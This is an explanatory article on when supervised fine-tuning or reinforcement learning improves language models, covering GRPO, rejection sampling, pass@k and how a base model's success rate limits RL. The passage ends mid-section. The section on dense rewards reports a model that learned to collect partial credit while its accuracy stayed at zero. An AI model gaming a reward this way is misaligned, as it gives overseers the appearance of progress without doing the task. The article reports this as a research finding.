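# Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for small and large language models, and how the base model limits what reinforcement learning can add

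## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: how each changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two standard ways to train a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In SFT, developers supply target answers, and training raises the model's probability of producing them. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. Developers use both methods to turn a general text predictor into a model that can act as an assistant, write programs or solve mathematical problems. A popular rule of thumb is to use SFT for small models and RL for large ones.

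### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model emits an end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

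$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training changes, and the RL literature calls $\pi_\theta$ the policy. Each answer sampled from the model is one attempt, and the success rate $p$ is the probability that an attempt earns the reward. If the model attempts the same problem a hundred times and gets eighty right, $p$ is about 0.8.

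Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both change a model by moving probability from some answers to others. The base model, meaning the model before either kind of training, sets the starting probabilities.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs pairs of a prompt and a target answer $y^*$. A human expert may have written the target, or a stronger model may have (distillation). The loss, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set beside its RL counterpart, is the negative log-likelihood of the target:

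$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

Suppose a target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is 0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303 = 3.219, and most of it comes from the third token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this sum, so the tokens with the lowest probabilities affect the adjustment most.

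During SFT, the model predicts each target token from the earlier *target* tokens, not from text it has generated, so it gets a full training signal even from an answer it would never have produced. This becomes a problem later, when the model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compare SFT with behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's actions. In behaviour cloning, small errors compound once the agent strays from situations the expert demonstrated.

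### Reinforcement learning, step by step

RL dispenses with the target answer and maximises the expected reward of the model's own attempts:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model writes one or more answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a score, called a reward. For mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final number with the known solution or runs unit tests, and returns 1 or 0. Where no such check exists, as with helpfulness, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. The training software then turns each reward into an advantage, a number that is positive for answers better than average and negative for worse ones, and updates the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage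 more likely.

The update takes some care to derive, because a verifier is an ordinary program and offers no gradient to follow. The way round this is the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which converts the gradient of the expected reward into an average over samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,]$$

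The reward only has to be a number. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates this average from sampled attempts and subtracts a baseline $b$, typically the average reward:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r-b$ is the advantage. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because probabilities always sum to one, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples.

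Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed and used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gets its baseline from a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In a group of eight attempts, two correct and six wrong, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 for each correct attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which add up to 1.5. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38 each. If all eight rewards are identical, every deviation is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. RL therefore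 makes little progress when the success rate is very low, because in most groups every attempt is wrong.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size when calculating the standard deviation, as above, while some software divides by one less. The version in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. Researchers disagree more substantively over whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. Doing so gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all attempts have the same outcome, and some researchers drop the division to remove that bias. Lambert points out that this also removes the extra weight from the hardest prompts, where a single success may be the most valuable result in the batch.

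GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model, a method borrowed from the older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token, it computes the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage pushes it, the token contributes no further gradient. GRPO needs less memory than PPO because it uses the group's mean reward in place of a second large network that predicts rewards. Many RL recipes add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, though Lambert reports that training with verifiers now often omits it.

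### Where the reward and the data come from

An outcome reward scores only the final answer. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a correct first step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the later mistake. A process reward also scores intermediate steps. GRPO can use process rewards by crediting each token with the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that come after it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, built both kinds of reward for a single competition problem whose answer is 117. Their outcome reward was 1 for an answer of 117 and 0 for anything else. For their process reward, a second language model read the working and gave partial credit for any of five intermediate results.

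The other distinction is between on-policy and off-policy data. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from people, another model or an older version of the same model. Ordinary SFT uses off-policy data. RL is on-policy in theory but slightly off-policy in practice, because developers take several update steps on each batch and the machines generating answers often use slightly older parameters than the machines doing the training.

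### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the link between the two

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning combines parts of SFT and RL. The model writes many answers to each prompt, a verifier checks them, and the developers discard the wrong ones and run ordinary SFT on the rest. An early example is the Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which repeats this loop, generating fresh reasoning with the newest model each time. *STaR* shows that the filter is itself a reward. If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gradient above keeps $\nabla\log\pi$ for correct samples and removes it for the others, just as discarding wrong answers does.

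How close is the connection? A short proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following Qin and Springenberg, makes it precise. Let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the samples. Provided that $\pi_0$ gives some probability to every answer that $\pi_\theta$ can produce, reweighting turns the RL objective into an average over the old model's samples, and the inequality $u\ge 1+\log u$ then gives

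$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,r\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\,[\,r\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,]+\text{const.}$$

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the correct samples, so SFT on a model's own successes pushes up a lower bound on its expected reward. The two sides are equal only at $u=1$, where the trained model still matches the model that generated the samples, and the bound loosens as the two models diverge. Rejection sampling should therefore track RL closely when the samples come from a recent version of the model and fall behind when they come from an older one.

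Two experiments fit that expectation. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, drawing new samples as training went on. Its average score on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with plain rejection sampling, to 56.1% with rejection sampling plus PPO's ratio and clipping, and to 56.3% with GRPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling with the ratio and clipping scored 27.6%, compared with 28.4% for GRPO. Training on successes alone improved the model faster at first, but its answers soon lost variety and GRPO overtook it.

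Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled the fine-tuning data only once and found a much wider gap between rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 73 prompts for a synthetic counting puzzle. The base model scored 67.3% on new problems, rejection-sampling fine-tuning 66.9% and GRPO 77.8%. Only rejection-sampling fine-tuning had a hyperparameter search, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its lower score. Resampling over three rounds raised its accuracy to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. GRPO also resampled at each of 300 steps and learned from failed attempts, but the experiment does not show how much each of these advantages contributed to the remaining gap.

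The method also keeps more answers from easy prompts than from hard ones, because the number of answers that survive the filter is proportional to the success rate. In Chaudhry's data, about one-third of the prompts were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 surviving answers came from them.

SFT on outside answers does not have this problem. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient in which the target gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ and every other answer gets zero. A target that the model would write once in a million attempts therefore gets an implied reward of a million. This exactly offsets the target's rarity, so SFT gives it the same weight however unlikely it is under the model. RL with a reward of 1 has no such correction, and an answer that is never sampled is not reinforced. Most of the differences between the two methods come from this difference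 in weighting.

### Counting successes: pass@k

If RL can only reinforce what the model sometimes samples, it matters whether the model produces a correct answer rarely or never. Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, hardly distinguishes the two cases. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. They show three example problems on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the hardest of these, a hundred attempts include at least one success about 39% of the time. Over their full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

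In practice nobody knows $p$, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead sample $n\ge k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and $k=5$, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts and 56 that avoid both successes, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. The naive formula with $p=0.2$ gives 0.67.

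A high pass@k is less useful to a user than it may look, because someone still has to pick out the correct attempt, but it is informative about the base model. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and pass@k at large $k$ roughly indicates its coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to good answers, including rare ones.

### Small models, large models and the usual order of training

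There is no official cutoff between small and large models. In the literature on SFT and RL, "small" usually means about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and "large" means tens of billions, up to roughly a trillion. The controlled experiments above all use small models, as do those of Clay and colleagues, whose models have about 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training models of this size takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it under many conditions, but applying the results to a model a hundred times larger requires further justification.

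What counts as a small or large model also changes over time. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues chose GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, partly because it was large enough to write reasoning worth training on. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of their programming problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-J, which is twenty times the size but was trained on far less code, solved 11.4%.

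Most developers use both methods, starting with SFT. This order became standard with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the recipe that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022 and that ChatGPT made famous. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then run RL against the reward model. It makes sense to start with SFT because a model that already answers in roughly the right form produces attempts worth scoring. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 later moved the emphasis to RL with verifiers, and some researchers, including Chaudhry, now apply RL to a pretrained model with no SFT stage.

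A developer with a particular model and a limited budget has to decide which method to use. The rule of thumb is to choose by parameter count. The mathematics of the two updates suggests choosing by the base model's success rate on the task instead. These criteria agree only to the extent that larger models succeed more often.

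## How often a model must already succeed for reinforcement learning to work

Consider a model that can give only two answers to a prompt, one correct and one wrong. A single parameter $\theta$, called a logit, sets the probability of the correct answer: $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. RL maximises the expected reward, which here equals $p$, while SFT on the correct answer maximises $\log p$. The gradients with respect to the logit are

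$$\text{RL: }\;\frac{dp}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\qquad\qquad\text{SFT: }\;\frac{d\log p}{d\theta}=1-p$$

At $p=0.5$ these are 0.25 and 0.5, so the two methods learn at similar speeds. At $p=0.001$ they are 0.000999 and 0.999, a thousandfold difference. The ratio is $1/p$, the extra weight SFT gives to a rare answer.

### How long a rare answer takes to learn

The difference compounds over a training run. Imagine a very large number of very small updates, and measure training time as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The logit moves at the speed of the gradient, and $p$ moves at $p(1-p)$ times the speed of the logit:

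$$\text{RL: }\;\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2\qquad\qquad\text{SFT: }\;\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)^2$$

A small $p$ slows RL twice, because the gradient is tiny and because a given change in the logit barely moves the probability. SFT has only the second problem. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, analyse this same model. Integrating the two equations gives the time needed to get from a starting rate $p_0$ to one half:

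$$T_{\text{RL}}=\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\qquad\qquad T_{\text{SFT}}=2-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For $p_0=0.001$, RL takes about 1,013 units of training time (1,000 − 1.0 + 13.8), and SFT takes about 7.9 (2 − 1.0 + 6.9).

| Starting success rate | SFT | RL | RL, divided by the group's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 | 19.7 |
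| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.000001 | 14.8 | 1,000,027 | 2,000 |

RL spends about half of its 1,013 units moving from 0.1% to 0.2%, so its learning curve looks flat for most of the run and then rises steeply. The two-answer model is simple, but Lin and Ie also prove that RL's time grows at least as fast as $1/p_0$ for any differentiable model with a bounded gradient of $\log p$.

In the last column of the table, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. The gradient therefore becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the time falls from 1,013 to 63. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, while plain RL maximises $p$ and rejection sampling comes close to maximising $\log p$.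 All three functions increase with $p$, so for a single prompt they have the same optimum and differ only in how quickly training reaches it.

However, the figure of 63 units assumes very large groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact average update for a group of any size, and its formula gives about 390 units for groups of eight. At a success rate of 0.001, more than 99% of such groups contain no correct attempt, so dividing by the spread has no effect on them.

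There is also a neat link to pass@k. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, expand the logarithm as a series and obtain

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. Likelihood training also includes the later terms, which give more weight to rare successes. To compare the two objectives, Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where the likelihood of the right label can be computed exactly. The classifier improved steadily with ordinary likelihood training. With REINFORCE and a reward of 1 for the right label, it made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of samples per image.

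### The same problem in language models

Lin and Ie tested the effect of the weighting on real language models by multiplying each example's RL gradient by $p^{-q}$. Setting $q=0$ gives RL, $q=1$ gives likelihood training, and values in between fall between the two. They gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 E4B questions and answers from three benchmarks, but did not describe the task or the required answer format. The smallest model's estimated success rate was at most one in a hundred million on every prompt in the first batch.

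GRPO scored zero on all three benchmarks with all three models. The new method also scored zero at $q=0$, even though it can get a training signal without sampling a correct answer. After each sampled chain of reasoning, it computes the probability of the correct answer directly, so its gradient is never exactly zero, but the gradient was too small for training to work. Raising $q$ to 0.75 took the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0 to 30.5% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Even the larger 8-billion-parameter model failed at 0.75 and needed 0.85. With task instructions in the prompt, GRPO reached 17.6% on FinQA with the smallest model.

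The weighting that speeds up learning also makes a model learn wrong answers faster. When Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the FinQA training answers with wrong ones, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% at $q=1$, but by less than one percentage point at $q=0.75$.

This difficulty predates language models. *Ray Interference* (2019) attributed learning plateaus in small RL problems to training on data generated by the current policy, which means that a policy that performs badly also learns slowly. The plateaus disappeared with supervised training or when a uniformly random policy chose the actions.

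### Groups that produce no update

Real training works with finite groups, and there the dependence on the success rate is starker. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts in a group are correct, Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update for the prompt is exactly

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\right)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct attempts and $\bar s_-$ is its average over the wrong ones. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is largest when half the attempts are correct and zero when all of them fail or all of them succeed.

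*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this on 190 problems from the MATH benchmark that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantage vanished on these problems, and the remaining update came mostly from the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The probability that all $G$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^G$, and the probability that all succeed is $p^G$. The chance of an informative group, one with at least one success and one failure, is therefore

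$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ | $G=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 92.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% | >99.9% |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 99.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. This wastes a good deal of computation. Using measured solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all wrong. Some training recipes, such as DAPO, discard these groups and sample more prompts. This makes each batch more useful, but it cannot produce a success on a prompt the model never solves.

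A better formula for the advantage can't make a model learn from a group with no successes either. Tajwar and colleagues' RL method averages over only the successful attempts, which brings it closer to likelihood training as the group grows, but it also makes no update when every attempt in a group fails. Davis and Recht state the general point: "No sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint."

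An informative group can still miss the behaviour a developer cares about. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens. Suppose a model solves a problem in half its attempts, nearly always by a familiar method but in 1% of attempts by a better one. By their formula, about 92% of groups of eight are informative but contain no example of the better method. The relevant success rate is therefore how often the model succeeds with the new behaviour, which may be far below its overall accuracy.

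### Counting successful groups in a puzzle world

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a small text game in which they could measure precisely how many successes a run needs. The model is in a room whose exit is blocked by obstacles, each with two tools beside it. A locked chest, for example, might have a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. Occasionally the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key looks the same in both cases.

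An ideal player weighs the two explanations. If a rule changes 5% of the time, one failure raises the probability of a change to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. Switching is the better choice when that probability is above about 44%, so the player should try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

The researchers trained their language models from scratch, mostly with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games from two scripted players. One player switched tools at sensible moments, and the other kept using the key until it had failed four times. The researchers varied the mix of games to control how often a model saw the right switch before RL, from one in 23 decisions after two failures to one in 23,000. They then ran GRPO without dividing by the spread, normally for 102,400 attempts, and tested each model on nine rules.

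When the switch appeared in one of 23 decisions in the training games, nine of ten runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, RL reduced the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The key still won most games, so training kept reinforcing it.

The results were close to all-or-nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. One number, which the researchers computed from the base model before training, predicted which runs would take off, meaning that they learned more than half of the rules. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt wins with the new tool:

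$$D=\sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^G\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that one attempt at problem $i$ switches and wins, and $r$ is the number of times that problem appears in the run. A run's chance of taking off was about 10% at $D=10$, 50% at $D\approx35$, and 90% at $D=80$.

The formula explains why larger groups did worse. With the most frequent switch and the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, three of ten with groups of 64, and one of ten with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little, because the first has already set the direction of the update. A larger group is more likely to be informative, as the earlier table shows, but the same number of attempts then covers fewer problems. At 256 attempts each, the budget covers only 400 problems, and if one in twenty has a changed rule, at most about 20 groups can contain a win with the hammer.

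Repeating problems makes a run more likely to succeed, because each presentation gives the model another chance to solve the problem. Presenting the same 400 problems eight times each, which also multiplied the number of attempts by eight, raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten. In a separate test with groups of four, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues held the number of groups fixed and varied only how often each problem appeared. Six of ten runs succeeded when every problem was new, and all ten did when each problem appeared 32 times. The formula predicts about six in both cases. It understates the benefit of repetition because it uses the base model's success rate, while the actual rate rises during training, and rises faster on problems the model has already practised.

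At one switch in 232 decisions, no run had succeeded on the usual budget. When the researchers gave ten runs four times that budget and ten runs eight times, 15 of the 20 took off, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted. Nine of ten seeds took off in one uninterrupted run, but only three of ten did when the same budget was split into eight restarts from the base model, because each restart discarded the progress made so far.

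A model did not have to succeed on every rule separately. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because successes on other rules had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. The two-answer model above leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt in isolation. In a real network, prompts share parameters, so a success on one can raise the success rate on another.

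The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and this training recipe. Runs with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser needed two to three times as many successful groups. Dividing by the group's spread raised the requirement by about half, although according to the two-answer model it should speed up the learning of rare answers. This is possibly because the division also enlarges updates from the many groups in which the key nearly always wins. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny. OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary pretraining, could not play whole games reliably enough for RL, and nobody has yet tested the count on a model of that kind.

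### Raising and suppressing the starting success rate

Clay and colleagues changed the starting success rate of pretrained models and then ran the same RL on each version. Their first task was to produce one exact sentence, a film quotation about a box of chocolates. They raised its probability in some copies of a model by fine-tuning on the sentence, and lowered it in others by training in the opposite direction. The reward was zero unless the whole sentence appeared.

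| Model | Unmodified: before RL | Unmodified: after RL | Raised: before RL | Raised: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The suppressed versions of all four models started at a success rate of zero and stayed there. Unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never produced the sentence in 10,000 samples and learned nothing. Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest, has less than a fifth of the parameters, but it started at 8% after fine-tuning and reached 92.5%. On this task, greater size did not make up for a lack of initial success. Unmodified Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned the sentence almost perfectly, which matches the flat-then-steep curve that the two-answer model predicts.

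The second task was the competition problem with the answer 117. Training with an outcome reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate from 3.9% to only 10.2%. Raising the starting rate to 26.6% brought the final rate to 85.9%, and when the starting rate was suppressed to zero, the final rate was also zero.

The starting success rate alone does not determine the final rate. Success rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the sentence task, but only from 3.9% to 10.2% on the mathematics task. The tasks and models differ, and chance may also have played a part, since puzzle-world runs near the threshold sometimes improved sharply and sometimes did not under the same settings.

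### Dense rewards and what they require

Clay and colleagues dispute the conclusion that RL can only strengthen what a model already does. They attribute this limit to all-or-nothing rewards, and argue that a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, can teach a behaviour whose starting probability is close to zero. Their results support this up to a point. On the competition problem, the process reward raised the unmodified model from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% for the outcome reward. Some of the resulting solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution. On the sentence task, they gave higher rewards to attempts that needed fewer single-character edits to match the target, which raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 48.8%.

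A model must succeed at something before RL can improve it, but with partial credit the first success can be much smaller than a full solution. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, provided the earlier ones are right. It completes all five about once in a thousand attempts, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. But 90% of those groups contain both attempts that get the first step right and attempts that do not, so RL can learn from a reward for the first step immediately. As the first step becomes reliable, more attempts reach the second, and so on.

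None of the models that started at 0.00% reached the target, even with a dense reward. Qwen2-1.5B, which started at 0.31%, reached only 7%. On the competition problem, the suppressed model learned only to collect partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the maximum possible without the correct answer, while its accuracy stayed at zero. The experiments show that dense rewards can make much lower starting rates workable, but not that RL can succeed from zero.

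To design a dense reward, a developer must also know what counts as progress. Computing an edit distance requires the target sentence, and a developer who has that sentence could use SFT instead. The process reward took a lot of work for a single competition problem. It needed a 32-billion-parameter checking model and intermediate results that the researchers had worked out in advance. They made later steps worth more than earlier ones, so that training would not favor collecting a few easy points, and added penalties for repeating steps and for leaving out a properly formatted final answer. Partial credit can also make results worse. On the sentence task, the version of Qwen3-1.7B with the raised starting rate matched the sentence less often under the dense reward than under the sparse one, probably because near-copies already scored well.

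Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, get a dense reward by changing the task. They give a 7-billion-parameter model both the question and the solution, and train it to write an explanation connecting them. The reward depends mainly on the probability that a second model, the student, assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. This reward can rank explanations from the start of training, before the model has solved any problem. The method still needs a known solution to every training problem, and it trains the model to explain solutions rather than find them.

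### Rare relative to a budget

Whether a behaviour is too rare for RL depends on how many attempts a developer can run. When $p$ is small, the expected number of successes is roughly $p$ times the number of attempts, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many attempts. If a model needs 35 successful groups, as in the puzzle world, and each group has eight attempts, a success rate of one in a thousand would require about 35,000 attempts, and one in a million about 35 million. A rate of one in a hundred million, the upper estimate for the smallest model in Lin and Ie's experiment, would require 3.5 billion. The first figure is modest, but the last is out of reach for most projects. Other tasks will have different thresholds, but the number of attempts needed should still be inversely proportional to $p$ as long as successes are rare.

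Developers can estimate the success rate before training by sampling the base model, but a model that scores zero on a test of ordinary size may still succeed often enough for RL to work with a larger budget. Ten thousand samples without a success rule out a rate above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.01%. The zero on the suppressed competition problem came from 128 samples, which rule out only rates above about 2.3%.

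## Coverage: what has been proved about the limit set by the base model

A base model's coverage is the probability it gives to good answers, however rare. Neither average accuracy nor the loss from supervised training measures it. Suppose two base models face the same problems, each with one correct answer. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on every problem. Model B gives it a probability close to 1 on 80% of the problems and 0.00001 on the rest.

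| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (pass@1) | 10% | 80% |
| Average loss on the correct answers | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| pass@100 | >99.9% | 80.0% |

Model B is far more accurate, but Model A is the better starting point for RL because many of its groups of attempts would mix successes and failures. Nearly every group from Model B would be all correct or all wrong. Strict support, the set of answers with a probability above zero, does not show which model is the better starting point, because both give every correct answer some probability.

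### Answers with probability zero

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for a hard limit using only the base model's support, the set of answers to which it gives nonzero probability. If the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, the model never samples that answer, so RL never reinforces it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues conclude that RL cannot add an answer to the base model's support, and that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as $k$ grows without limit.

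Wu and colleagues also give the standard reply, which is that the theorem's condition never holds for a language model. The model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every answer has a positive probability. Pass@k therefore tends to 1 for both models as $k$ grows, and this limit doesn't distinguish them. Sampling software can create true zeros by discarding unlikely tokens, but the network's probabilities stay positive, and updates on other answers can raise them.

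Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small cutoff, such as one in 10,000, below which training is unlikely to sample an answer. RL can move answers across a cutoff like this. Suppose training includes a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the base model $\pi_0$. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the total probability of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of five. The probability of an individual correct answer would then rise from 0.00005 to 0.00025 and cross the cutoff. The ratios between the probabilities of correct answers do not change, so a method that accounted for 1% of correct answers still does. The ideal update cannot lower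 pass@k for any $k$, so if real training lowers it, the cause must be a departure from the ideal, such as finite samples or parameters shared between prompts.

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much probability an update can give to an answer below the cutoff, but it is loose. One cautious choice of settings is $e^{1/\beta}=1.1$, no added exploration, and a previous drift from the base model of at most 0.01, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio of probabilities. Even then, the bound permits a probability of about 0.16, more than a thousand times the cutoff. A more useful theory has to describe how much harder learning becomes as the starting probability falls.

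### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by comparing the base model with the ideal policy $\pi^*$ above. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*)=\sup_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

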